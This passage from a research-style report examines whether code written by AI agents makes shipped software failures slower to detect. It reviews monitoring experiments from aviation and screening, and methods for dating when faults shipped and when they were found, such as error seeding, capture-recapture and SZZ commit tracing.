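| Kessel and Wickens | 18 students | Sudden change in the controls | Faster when steering | More accurate when steering |
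| Ephrath and Curry | 15 pilots | Drift off the flight path | Faster when watching | Missed only when steering |
| Van den Eijkel and colleagues | 20 pilots | Gradual engine failure | 20.75 s steering, 20.4 s watching | None missed |
| Van den Eijkel and colleagues | 20 pilots | Ice | 69.8 s steering, 77.7 s watching | Noticed only at the stall: 2 steering, 8 watching |

Together, these findings support the prediction that monitoring slows detection when the person doing the work would get signs of trouble that the monitor does not, and when nothing else shows the problem. They do not support a general rule that people who monitor a system notice its failures more slowly.

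### How much depends on the kind of failure

The kind of failure usually affects detection time much more than whether the person is steering or watching. Vreuls and colleagues also timed how long pilots took to notice that the autopilot had failed. In a passive failure, the autopilot stopped responding to its inputs. In a "softover" failure, it moved the controls and tilted the aircraft by about a quarter of a degree per second. With only the ordinary instruments, pilots took an average of 15.68 seconds to respond to passive failures and 7.15 seconds to respond to softover failures.

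With the ordinary instruments, pilots also missed far more passive failures (21 of 72) than drifts (2 of 72). The experimenters counted a failure as missed if the pilot had not noticed it within 30 seconds. Gawron's review gives 39 and 5 missed out of 216 each, which is correct but includes runs with extra warning lights. If the average detection times cover only the failures that pilots noticed, counting each miss as 30 seconds raises them to about 20 seconds for passive failures and 8 seconds for drifts. The true averages would be higher, because the missed failures would have gone unnoticed for longer than 30 seconds.

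A caution light that indicated only that something was wrong did little to help pilots detect passive failures. They took 14.34 seconds on average to respond and missed 16 of 72 failures. A panel that also identified the failed part reduced the time to 8.43 seconds and the misses to 2. Five of those seconds were a delay built into the simulated alarm, which had to collect enough evidence before it lit up. With the caution light alone, false alarms rose slightly, and Vreuls and colleagues suspected that the pilots were guessing. For software, this suggests that an alert that error rates have risen may help much less than one that identifies the change responsible.

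In a later simulator experiment that Gawron describes, Beringer (1996) gave 29 pilots several autopilot malfunctions. They took between 21.2 and 85.1 seconds to respond when the nose drifted by 0.2 degrees per second, and between 11.8 and 53.8 seconds when the aircraft rolled by 6 degrees per second. The slowest pilot took four times as long as the fastest to respond to the drift, and some pilots responded to it sooner than others did to the obvious roll. Response times varied even more among the 24 pilots tested by Beringer and Harris (1997). They took between about 1 and 5 seconds to respond to a runaway roll, and between 12.7 and 263 seconds to respond to a slowly drifting attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is level.

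None of these figures compares automated with manual control. They show that anyone comparing human and agent code without matching the kinds of fault could easily mistake a difference in the mix of failures for an effect of monitoring.

### When failures are rare or other work competes

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that after about 20 minutes, people who also had other tasks were substantially worse at detecting an automatic system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They took this as evidence of complacency. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or varied.

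Everyone in this comparison was monitoring automation, so it does not show whether people working by hand would have done better. A steady system made people less watchful only when they had something else to do, which limits Bainbridge's point about a long acceptable record. That condition applies to a programmer who approves agents' changes between other tasks, but not to a tester who only looks for faults.

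Gawron also summarises 1996 work by Parasuraman and colleagues that did compare the two modes. While people steered and managed fuel by hand, they either looked after an engine system themselves or monitored an automatic system that did it. They detected 70 percent of the engine malfunctions when they did the job themselves and fewer than 40 percent when they monitored. This is the review's clearest result in favour of Bainbridge, but it concerns how many failures people missed, and Gawron gives no detection times. She also doesn't say whether malfunctions were equally common in both modes.

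In another of their experiments, people detected a smaller share of automation failures when the automation was more reliable. This resembles the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. For example, someone searching bags for weapons is more likely to miss a weapon if one bag in a thousand contains one than if half the bags do.

The low-prevalence effect differs from the latency hypothesis because it depends on a change in the failure rate. Suppose agents reduce escaped failures from 20 a week to 10, and people become so used to good work that the mean latency rises from 4 weeks to 8. The number of live failures stays at 80. Automation has slowed detection, but perhaps only by making failures rarer. Under the latency hypothesis, latency would rise even if 20 failures still escaped every week.

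Both effects matter to a company. To separate them, a researcher has to compare human and automated work with the same failure rate, or vary the failure rate within each.

### From seconds in a simulator to weeks after release

The time differences in these experiments are too small to matter in shipped work, where eight more seconds would add almost nothing to a latency of several weeks. In most of the experiments, the failure also began to affect what people could see or feel almost at once. Many software faults have no noticeable effect until something triggers them, and the experiments don't measure the delay before that trigger.

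The share of failures people miss may be more useful than how quickly they respond, because someone who misses one sign of a software fault usually has to wait for the next, which may come days later. Suppose a fault produces one sign a week. If people recognise 70 percent of signs when they did the work themselves and 40 percent when they only monitored it, as in the engine task, the fault goes undetected for an average of 1.4 weeks when they did the work and 2.5 weeks when they monitored it. The detection rates in Wickens and Kessel's first experiment reverse the order, giving 2.1 weeks for people who did the work and 1.4 weeks for monitors. The estimate therefore depends more on which experiment better resembles software than on the exact numbers in either.

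This calculation assumes that people have the same chance of recognising every new sign, which Wickens and Kessel give reason to doubt. They describe detection as comparing what a person observes with a mental model of normal behaviour. If a failure lasts long enough, that model begins to include it. Users and staff of a product with a live failure may likewise come to see a slow page or an odd total as normal. The detection hazard would then fall with time, and some failures would last much longer than the average suggests.

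The experiments may also overstate how well people monitor systems in ordinary work. Kessel and Wickens's students had a failure about every 30 seconds, in runs that lasted only two and a half minutes. Vreuls and colleagues acknowledged that their pilots must soon have realised that something would fail on every approach. In the 2025 experiment, six of the eight flights included a problem. Bainbridge thought people would stop looking after a system had worked acceptably for a long time, which none of these systems had done. On the other hand, the participants usually had to respond within seconds or minutes, while a programmer can look again at a suspicious change the next day.

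Bainbridge's argument is mainly about rare failures, so a direct test would make failures equally rare in both conditions. Equal rates are easy to arrange when failures are frequent, but testing rare failures takes many hours. If one failure occurred every ten hours, a person would need to work 300 hours in each condition to encounter 30 failures, the number Wickens and Kessel's students had in each of theirs.

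## Why a flat error count does not settle the question

The number of failures a team finds each week depends on both how many escape and how quickly people find them. The failures people find this week shipped at different times, some last week and some months ago. To get the expected number of detections, take the escapes from each past week, multiply them by the probability of detection after exactly that delay, and add the results:

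D(t) = E(t) f(0) + E(t − 1) f(1) + E(t − 2) f(2) + …

In this sum, called a convolution, D(t) is the expected number of detections in week t, E(t − s) is the number of failures that escaped s weeks earlier, and f(s) is the probability that someone first recognises a failure s weeks after it ships.

If 20 failures escape every week, every E is 20, and D is 20 times the sum of all the f(s), which is the probability that anyone ever finds a given failure. If people eventually find every failure, the sum is 1 and the count settles at 20 a week, whether detection takes a day or a year on average. If they find only nine in ten, the count settles at 18, again regardless of how long detection takes. Latency affects the count only while latency is changing and for some time afterwards.

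### What the count shows when detection slows

In the earlier example, 20 failures escape each week and the detection hazard suddenly halves from 0.25 to 0.125 for every live failure, so live failures climb from 80 towards 160. People then find an eighth of the live failures each week, so they detect 20 − 10e^(−t/8) failures a week, where t is the number of weeks since the change.

| Weeks after the hazard halves | Live failures | Detections per week |
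|---|---|---|
| Just before | 80 | 20.0 |
| 0 | 80 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 89 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 111 | 13.9 |
| 8 | 131 | 16.3 |
| 13 | 144 | 18.0 |
| 26 | 157 | 19.6 |
| 52 | 160 | 20.0 |

In the first weeks, a dashboard of failures found would show the weekly count falling by half, which would look like an improvement in quality. A year later, it would again show 20 a week, as it did before the change, but the product would contain twice as many live failures.

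Over the whole period, 80 more failures escape than people find, so the number of live failures rises by 80. The company could spot this gap if it knew how many failures escaped, but the dashboard shows only detections.

The dip can also be much shallower. Suppose the company switches from programmers to agents overnight, and only failures in the agents' changes have the lower hazard. Detections then fall to a low of 15 a week about five and a half weeks after the switch. If the company switches gradually over a year, the same 80 missing detections amount to about 1.5 a week. A weekly count that averages 20 typically varies by four or five through chance alone, so nobody would notice the drop.

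Faster detection makes the count misleading in the opposite direction. If the hazard rises from 0.125 to 0.25, perhaps because the company has set agents to search for bugs, the count jumps from 20 to 40 a week and then falls back to 20. The jump looks like a collapse in quality, although the number of live failures is falling from 160 to 80.

Dividing the count by output does not solve the problem if output is growing, because this week's detections come mostly from earlier weeks, when the company shipped less. If output grows at a rate g, failures found this week per change shipped this week equal the escape rate times h/(h + g). With growth of 2 percent a week and a true escape rate of 2 percent, the dashboard shows 1.85 percent when the hazard h is 0.25 and 1.72 percent when it is 0.125. Slower detection lowers the apparent error rate and keeps it lower for as long as output keeps growing.

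### A company with more output and steady quality measures

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double output per engineer with AI. The company measured output by merged pull requests, the bundles of changes that programmers submit for review. Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

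The company's rough measures of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. In the 7 or 14 days after merging a change labelled as AI-written, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that a growing number of pull requests dilutes the share of reverts, and that these measures miss defects and incidents.

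A 14-day window also misses more failures when detection is slower. At a hazard of 0.25 a week, people find 39 percent of failures within 14 days, but at 0.125 they find only 22 percent. If detection had slowed by that much, AI-written changes would have appeared to need fewer fixes. The steady measures are therefore compatible with more escapes and slower detection. They are equally compatible with an unchanged or lower escape rate, because the automated reviewers may have caught faults that people used to miss.

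### Inattention and dilution

Detection can slow down even if everyone is as careful as before. Suppose staff look for failures by re-examining recent changes. The detection hazard is then

h = c × q,

where c is the number of checks each change gets per week and q is the chance that a check reveals a fault that is there. Inattention lowers q. Dilution lowers c, because the same amount of checking has to cover more changes.

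If output doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 changes a week and checking effort stays fixed, each change gets half the checking. The hazard halves from 0.25 to 0.125, and the mean latency doubles from 4 weeks to 8. Because the escape rate is still 2 percent, 40 failures now escape each week. Live failures eventually reach 40 × 8 = 320, four times the earlier number. Detections on the dashboard settle at 40 a week, or 2 percent of changes, the same share as before.

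Shipping more features can also spread use more thinly. If a company ships twice as many features to the same number of customers, each feature may get half as much use, and customers will take longer to trigger a fault in it. More staff or more careful reviewers would only partly solve this.

Dilution would also occur if a company hired twice as many programmers and no more testers. Automation can still slow detection this way, but dilution differs from the loss of attention that Bainbridge described. The remedy for dilution is more hours of checking, which might help little if the staff are inattentive.

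To tell dilution from inattention, a company has to record how much checking each change gets as well as what the checks find. It can also give reviewers changes with known faults and a fixed amount of time for each. If reviewers find as many of the known faults as they did before output doubled, but each change now gets half as much checking in normal work, the cause is dilution. If checking per change is the same but reviewers find fewer of the known faults, the cause is inattention. Comparing human and agent work also helps, because dilution should slow detection in both, whereas misplaced trust in agents should mainly affect the agents' changes.

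Code review records mostly suggest dilution, though they cover checks before release. At the company He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month after output grew, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Changes labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review than comparable changes and received about 9 percent more comments, so reviewers were apparently not taking less care with AI-written work in particular.

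Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined pull requests in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of its earlier level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46 percent for other changes. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183 percent. The same number of comments spread over 2.83 times as much code would give 35 percent of the earlier rate, so the growth in code output alone could explain a fall of this size. The comparison is rough because the output figure is a median for regular contributors, while the comment rates pool many projects. Some of the "other" changes probably contain AI-written code that left no trace.

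Heavy workloads can also cause inattention. CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners began to miss more prohibited items after ten minutes when their workload was high. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, report that AI-assisted work adds to reviewers' burden and can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. In their survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, using AI for review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up with the volume. AI review may still help, since the developers with the most difficulty may have been the keenest to try it. If a company hires more checkers and latency falls, part of the improvement may be because the checkers are less tired.

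### Planting known failures

A company can estimate how many real failures escaped by planting known ones and measuring what share of them people find. Harlan Mills of IBM described this method, called error seeding, in a 1972 report. Suppose a company plants 20 failures in a batch of changes, and people find 8 of them, or 40 percent, along with 24 real ones. If they also found 40 percent of the real failures, the batch contained 24 / 0.4 = 60 real failures, and 36 of them are still undetected.

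With only 20 planted failures, the estimate is imprecise. Finding 8 of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 22 to 61 percent, which puts the number of real failures between about 40 and 110.

The estimate also assumes that planted failures are as hard to find as real ones. If people find real failures only half as often as planted ones, the true number is 120, not 60. If they find 60 percent of the real failures, the true number is 40.

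*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested this assumption on 17 programs that different people had written for the same task. The experimenters made 408 versions with one seeded error each and measured how long each version ran, on average, before it failed. Both seeded errors and the programs' original errors could be arbitrarily hard to find. The experimenters took this as support for the two kinds being roughly equally difficult to find, but the support is weak because two groups can cover the same range of difficulty and still differ on average. Errors of the same type also varied in difficulty, and a seeded error occasionally corrected an original one.

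Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, concluded that faults planted by hand were harder to detect than real ones. They ran random sets of 100 tests on eight C programs. One program, from the European Space Agency, had 38 real faults. The other seven had faults that people had planted by hand and tried to make realistic. Andrews and colleagues also used a computer to generate faults in all eight programs through simple edits, such as deleting a statement or reversing a condition. The tests caught these generated faults about as often as the real ones, but caught the hand-planted ones less often. The study's main weakness is that all the real faults came from one program.

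Neither experiment settles the question for shipped work, where real failures have already passed every check before release. Planted failures must have passed the same checks, or they will be too easy to detect, and they must produce similar signs. A company can't responsibly corrupt its customers' invoices to see whether anyone notices, so it will probably plant harmless faults. People might find those by reading the code, but they won't notice them from their effects. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* quotes a standard guide on another danger of planting harmful faults: "Inserting faults into software involves the obvious risk of leaving them there".

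Airports have planted failures on a much larger scale. Their threat image projection systems insert pictures of weapons and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags and record whether the screener notices. Schwaninger and Wales write in *One year later* that the principle is older than airport screening, and quote a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspection.

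Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, compared about 1.2 million planted images at one airport with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79 percent of the real items and a larger share of the planted images. The planted images may be easier to spot because some look unrealistic. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of the planted images unrealistic. But screeners who found more of the planted images also found more of the real items. Buser and colleagues concluded that planted images can be used to compare screeners, or one period with another, even though results from those images exaggerate how many real items screeners find.

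The same reasoning makes planted failures more useful for testing the latency hypothesis than for counting escapes. If planted failures are twice as easy to find as real ones in both human and agent work, both measured latencies will be too short, but the hazard ratio can still be right. The ratio will be wrong if the planted failures resemble people's mistakes more than agents', as they may if programmers write them. A company could instead reuse real faults made by programmers and agents, but its records contain only the faults somebody found, so the hardest to find would be missing.

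Planting failures can also change how people behave. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, 2.9 percent of bags contained a planted image, and one purpose of such systems is to make threats less rare so that screeners miss fewer of them. A company that plants 20 failures a week alongside 20 real ones may make its staff more alert or, as Bainbridge warned, make them distrust the system. People may also learn to recognise the planted failures. Screeners' hit rates rose over the four years of the airport study, and Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from greater skill rather than familiarity with the images.

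### Comparing two independent audits

Two audits can be used to estimate how many failures remain undetected, without planting any failures. For example, two people separately examine the same batch of changes. The first finds 30 failures and the second finds 24, including 12 that the first also found. The first auditor found half of the second auditor's failures. If the first auditor also found half of all the failures in the batch, there would be 60 in total. The two auditors found 42 different failures between them, so 18 would remain undetected.

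Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Pollock (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Models*, calls the simplest version the Petersen model. If the two catches contain n₁ and n₂ animals and m animals appear in both, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m, here 30 × 24 / 12. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* credits Eick and colleagues with the idea of applying the method to software inspection, which they did in 1992.

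The formula undercounts failures if some are easier to find than others, because both auditors will tend to find the easy ones. Suppose there are 100 failures. Each auditor has a 60 percent chance of finding each of the 40 easy ones and a 10 percent chance of finding each of the 60 hard ones. On average, each finds 30, with 15 in common, so the formula gives 60 instead of 100.

This problem is common in practice. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) reports that software development does not fully meet the method's assumptions, so the method underestimates the faults that remain. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) recommends a model that allows some failures to be harder to find than others, and an estimator called the jackknife, which extrapolates from the failures that only a few auditors found. This approach needs more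 than two auditors to help much. With two, the simplest jackknife takes the number of different failures found and adds half the number that only one auditor found. In the example above, this also gives 60.

Padberg (2002), in *Defect Content Estimation for Inspections*, was harsher, saying that studies had found the estimates "far too unreliable". He was presenting a rival method, but he could cite published studies.

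The estimate will also be wrong if the auditors influence each other. If they divide the work between them, they will find few of the same failures and the estimate will be too high. It will be too high as well if they describe the same failure so differently that nobody recognises the match. Two AI agents built on the same model may share blind spots, which would make the estimate too low even if they never see each other's reports.

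### Auditing shipped work at random

A company can also pick shipped changes at random and examine each one far more thoroughly than usual. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track random samples of AI-generated work and report both the share with defects and how long it took to discover them. To estimate the escape rate, the company has to sample from all the changes it shipped in a given period, including those it has since fixed or withdrawn. Auditors who look only at code still in use will miss the failures that people have already found and removed.

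Suppose auditors examine 500 changes and find failures in 8, or 1.6 percent. If a deep audit finds 80 percent of the failures present, the estimated escape rate is 2 percent. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be from about 0.9 to 3.9 percent. The 80 percent is itself an estimate. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) gives methods for estimating both the defect rate and how often inspectors miss defects. According to the paper, knowing which defects two inspectors both found should make the estimates more precise. A second audit of part of the sample would therefore be useful.

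Comparisons between people and agents also depend on the audit finding both kinds of fault equally well. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* cautions that current methods may catch human errors better than AI errors. If the true escape rate is 2 percent for both, but auditors find 80 percent of people's failures and only 50 percent of agents' failures, the measured rate will be 1.6 percent for people and 1 percent for agents. The failures auditors miss may also be the ones that go undetected longest in use, in which case the audit would make agents look better on latency too.

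Bodkin and colleagues propose a different kind of sampled audit, in which an independent auditor asks the people responsible for a piece of AI research to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, they must stop work on it. The audit would show whether staff have the knowledge that Bainbridge thought monitors lose. It would not measure the escape rate, because people can understand a piece of work well and still overlook a fault in it.

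*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) argues that the decision to release software should depend on how likely users are to encounter an undiscovered defect, which an estimate of the number of remaining faults doesn't measure. Ten faults in a payment page may matter more than a hundred in a tool nobody opens. This is a good objection to using the count as a measure of risk, but a test of the latency hypothesis still needs the count to establish that the escape rate is the same for both kinds of work.

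Random audits require large samples when failures are rare. To distinguish reliably between escape rates of 1 and 2 percent, even perfect auditors would need to examine about 2,300 changes in each group. The same audits could help measure detection latency if the auditors pick changes that shipped eight weeks earlier and record which failures nobody had yet found. If the detection hazard is 0.25 a week, about 14 percent of failures would still be undetected by then, compared with 37 percent at 0.125. Comparing the groups reliably would take about 50 failures in each, which at a 2 percent escape rate means about 2,500 deep audits of human changes and as many of agents' changes.

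## Dating when a failure shipped and when it was detected

A company knows exactly when it planted a failure, but it has to use records kept for other purposes to work out when a real failure shipped and when it was detected. A version-control system records when a programmer saved each change, an issue tracker when somebody reported a problem, and a monitoring log when an alarm went off. These times can differ from the actual shipping and detection dates by days or months.

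### The fields of a usable record

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) describes a log in which developers recorded each defect's type, when they discovered it, the phases of work in which it arose and was removed, and how many minutes it took to find and fix. A log for measuring latency also needs an entry for every change that shipped, including those with no known failure, because the escape rate is a share of all changes.

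The table shows such a record for an invented fault. A shop's billing program should give a discount on orders of ten or more items, but the programmer typed "more than ten".

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Unit of work | One change to the billing code |
| Shipping date | January 8 |
| Who or what wrote it | A programmer, without AI help |
| Review received | One human reviewer, no comments |
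| First harm | January 15, when a customer who ordered ten items paid full price |
| Detection date | April 2 |
| Detector | An engineer, after a customer complained |
| Severity | Wrong charge on some orders |
| End of follow-up | June 30, when the company closed its records |

The detection latency is 84 days, of which 77 came after the first harm.

The unit of work should be something the company can release and withdraw separately. Its size also affects the escape rate. If agents split a feature into five small changes where a programmer would have made one, their rate per change will be lower even if the feature contains the same faults.

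The shipping date is the day the change first reached any user. The programmer may have saved the change much earlier, particularly if the company releases monthly or deploys new code switched off and turns it on later.

Severity should describe what a fault can do to a user who encounters it, not the total damage it causes. Total damage tends to grow the longer a fault goes undetected, so a scale based on it would make severe faults look slower to detect even if severity had no effect on detection time.

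A blank detection date is hard to interpret unless the record also shows how long people had a chance to find the failure. *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction* (2021), which covers more than 4,000 defects in 19 open-source projects, warns that code in recent releases can look free of defects because nobody has discovered them yet. Follow-up ends on the day the company deletes the code or stops logging bugs for it.

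### Tracing a fix back to the change that caused the bug

Most bug records don't identify the change that introduced the bug. Researchers usually infer it with SZZ, a method that Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. *Leveraging the Defects Life Cycle to Label Affected Versions and Defective Classes* (Vandehei, da Costa and Falessi, 2020) illustrates SZZ with a bug in Hadoop, a program for handling large data sets. The developers had passed the wrong object as a file path, so the program could not find the file.

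1. Find a commit (a saved set of changes) that fixed a bug, for example by searching commit messages for the bug's number. In this case the fix replaced `getFileChecksum(f)` with `getFileChecksum(res.remainingPath)`.
2. Take the code that the fix removed, here `getFileChecksum(f)`, and assume that it contained the fault.
3. Look up which commit last changed that code before the fix. Version-control systems have a command for this, called `blame` in Git. SZZ treats the commit it finds as the one that introduced the bug.

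*Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) states the underlying assumption that a change introduces a bug by adding lines that the fix later removes. Three variations on the billing example show what happens when that assumption is false. In each, every commit ships on the day it is made, and an engineer detects the failure on April 2.

| What happened | True shipping date | SZZ's date | True latency | Latency from SZZ |
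|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong comparison shipped on January 8. On March 5, somebody renamed a variable on the same line. | January 8 | March 5 | 84 days | 28 days |
| Code shipped on January 8 without a check for negative quantities. The fix only adds the check. | January 8 | None | 84 days | Unknown |
| Code from January 8 correctly read prices in euros. On March 5, a change to another file began sending them in cents. The fix edits the January code. | March 5 | January 8 | 28 days | 84 days |

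Vandehei and colleagues cite a finding that 19.9 percent of the lines removed in fixes relate to refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, such as by renaming a variable.

The missing check is a fault of omission. Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *AGENTSZZ* that 17.47 percent of bug fixes in a large Linux kernel data set delete or modify no lines. In another 7.20 percent, the commit that introduced the bug changed different files from the fix. Tracing lines therefore cannot work for almost a quarter of the cases. A study that drops these failures will underestimate average latency if they take unusually long to notice.

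In the euro example, the January code was correct when it shipped. A reasonable rule is to date a failure from the first shipped version in which some permitted input gives a wrong result. Under this rule, the billing program's failure dates from March 5. Google's Service Control failure dates from May 29, because the code could not handle blank fields when it shipped, even though nobody entered any until June.

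Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, found four such cases among 79 Java bugs. In each, an earlier commit contained a hidden weakness, and a later one exposed it by changing how the program used the code. They ran a test that passed before the later commit and failed after it. Such a test is the most direct way to apply the rule, but someone has to write one for each failure.

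These mistakes can also assign a failure to the wrong author. Suppose a programmer wrote the January code and an agent made the March change. In the refactoring example, SZZ attributes the programmer's fault to the agent and records a short latency. In the euro example, it attributes the agent's failure to the programmer and records a long latency. If agents mostly modify older human code, the misassigned records will show short latencies for agents and long ones for people, which could hide slower detection of agents' failures.

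A fault may also come from two commits. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial commit histories to find out where SZZ tools go wrong. In one history, two commits each add part of a faulty condition, and tracing the line leads only to the later one. The later date is right for measuring latency if the failure first appeared then, but the record should list both commits.

Higo and colleagues ran four SZZ tools in nine configurations on 279 such histories. No configuration solved any of the 17 histories with faults of omission or deletion, and in the 14 where the fix only added code, none returned a commit. PyDriller, a widely used tool, solved 161 histories, while always choosing the second commit solved 160. Because the histories are artificial, these results can't show how often a tool would be right on real projects, and are more useful for identifying particular weaknesses.

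### How accurate the methods are

To measure accuracy on real projects, researchers need bugs whose origin is already known. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) collected fixes in which the developers named the commit that introduced the bug. Linux developers often name this commit in a standard line of the commit message.

Studies usually report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of identified commits that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of true bug-introducing commits that the method identifies. The score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), and a perfect method scores 1.

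RA-SZZ is a variant designed to ignore refactoring. LLM4SZZ, from 2025, uses a language model to evaluate candidate commits. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) introduces SZZ-Agent, which can search the history of every file the fix touched when tracing lines fails. It also presents a simpler version in which the agent picks directly from a list of candidates. Kondo and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the project's history and the fix, without prescribing a search method.

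| Method | F1, Linux kernel (Risse and Böhme) | F1, 79 Java bugs (Kondo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| RA-SZZ | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| LLM4SZZ | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| SZZ-Agent | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Simpler agent | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Claude Code, free search | – | 0.77 |

The two columns use different language models and slightly different scoring, so only comparisons within a column are safe. On the Java bugs, the original SZZ found 66 percent of the commits that introduced the bugs, but 72 percent of the commits it identified were wrong. RA-SZZ was designed to correct one of the original's known errors, but it did no better than the original in either study.

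The agents' advantage does not seem to come from having seen the answers in training. Risse and Böhme tested SZZ-Agent on Linux fixes published after its model's training data ended, where it scored 0.81. Kondo and colleagues removed clues to the answer from the fix messages and blocked internet access. Claude Code took about 50 seconds and 17 cents per bug, so a company could trace a thousand bugs for about $170.

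Kondo and colleagues also examined the 22 bugs on which Claude Code had disagreed with the developers' label at least once. They concluded that Claude Code was wrong in six, that the developers were wrong in seven, and that nine were ambiguous or incomplete. After they corrected or removed these labels, 67 bugs remained and Claude Code's score rose to 0.94. Its score would probably be lower in ordinary use, because a real record would contain ambiguous bugs like the ones they excluded. They also checked only bugs on which Claude Code had disagreed with the label, so they would have missed any where both gave the same wrong answer.

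All these scores may also be optimistic because they come from bugs whose origin a developer could name. F1 treats a one-day error the same as a two-year error. A study of latency should check a sample of its estimated dates by hand and report how many days off they are, separately for human and agent work.

### Finding the detection date

The date of the fix is easy to find but a poor substitute for the detection date, because it includes the time spent on diagnosis and repair, which was about four weeks for the median escaped bug in Cotroneo and colleagues' data. Suppose people's failures take an average of 4 weeks to detect, agents' failures take 8, and both take another 4 weeks to diagnose and repair. The average times from shipping to fix are then 8 and 12 weeks, so the ratio between them falls from 2 to 1.5. If agents diagnose and repair their own failures in 1 week, the averages are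 8 and 9 weeks, and the difference almost disappears.

Errors in the start and end dates can also partly cancel out. If the company fixed the discount fault on April 20, measuring from SZZ's date of March 5 to the fix gives a latency of 46 days, compared with the true figure of 84.

An issue report is better evidence because somebody must have recognised a problem before reporting it. *A Defect is Being Born* (2026) describes a method that dates a defect's discovery by when the report was created, separately from the versions that introduced and fixed the defect. The report still gives only the latest possible detection date. An engineer may have mentioned the problem in a chat a week earlier, or a customer may have sent a complaint that support staff took for a misunderstanding. The record should include separate dates for the complaint and the recognition. When several reports describe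 the same failure, the earliest one provides the detection date.

The report date can also be used to check SZZ's results, since a commit made after somebody reported the bug cannot have introduced it. Some SZZ tools discard such commits.

Alerts have exact times, but an alert that staff dismiss or misread is not a detection, as happened in the Michigan pipeline rupture. A useful log records both when the alert went off and when somebody first linked it to a real failure. A rollback, which restores an earlier version of the software, shows that somebody had noticed trouble by then, often well before the repaired code was ready. But if the rollback withdrew fifty changes at once, it does not show which one was faulty.

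### Assigning failures to periods

A company that wants to know whether its failures changed after it introduced agents also has to decide whether each failure belongs to the period before or after the switch. If it goes by the date of the report, it will put many failures in the wrong period. For example, if 20 failures escape each week and the detection hazard is 0.25 a week, 63 percent of the failures found in the first four weeks after the switch come from code that shipped before it.

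In *Learning from Past Mistakes*, Goruslu (2026) avoided this problem by assigning each defect to the period in which the developer had committed the faulty code. The study compared the defects of 19 developers at a large software company in the three months before they began receiving regular feedback on their errors and the three months after. The average fell from 0.42 to 0.34 defects per task, and 16 of the 19 developers improved. Goruslu treats this as a tentative association because there was no control group and the company changed its reviews and processes at the same time. The count includes only defects reported during testing or later.

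Using the commit date creates a different problem, because people have had less time to find failures in newer code. Suppose a company compares two successive 13-week periods and closes its records at the end of the second. At a hazard of 0.25 a week, people would by then have found about 99 percent of the failures from the first period but only 70 percent of those from the second. The number of known failures would fall by 29 percent even without any improvement. The comparison is fair only if each change has the same length of follow-up or the analysis allows for the difference.

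### Failures dated only between limits

The evidence often shows only that a failure shipped, or was detected, between two dates. Suppose a company ships every day but saves a copy of its program only once a month. A fault is present in the copy from March 1 but not in the one from February 1. A support message on April 26 hints at the problem, and an engineer's report on May 10 identifies it. The latency is then between 56 and 98 days. The record should keep all four dates, because a single best guess would hide the uncertainty. Statistical methods can use such ranges directly.

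*Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) uses the last version in which the researchers could reproduce a fault to estimate when it entered the program. The fault must have existed by that version, but it may be older.

Some issue trackers have a field for the versions a bug affects, which would narrow the range. Vandehei and colleagues examined about 125,000 defects in 212 open-source projects and found the field unusable for 51 percent of them. They proposed estimating the version that introduced a defect by assuming that, within a project, the number of versions from introduction to fix is a roughly constant multiple of the number from report to fix. If the multiple is three and the fix came two versions after the report, the estimate is that the defect entered the program six versions before the fix, or four before the report.

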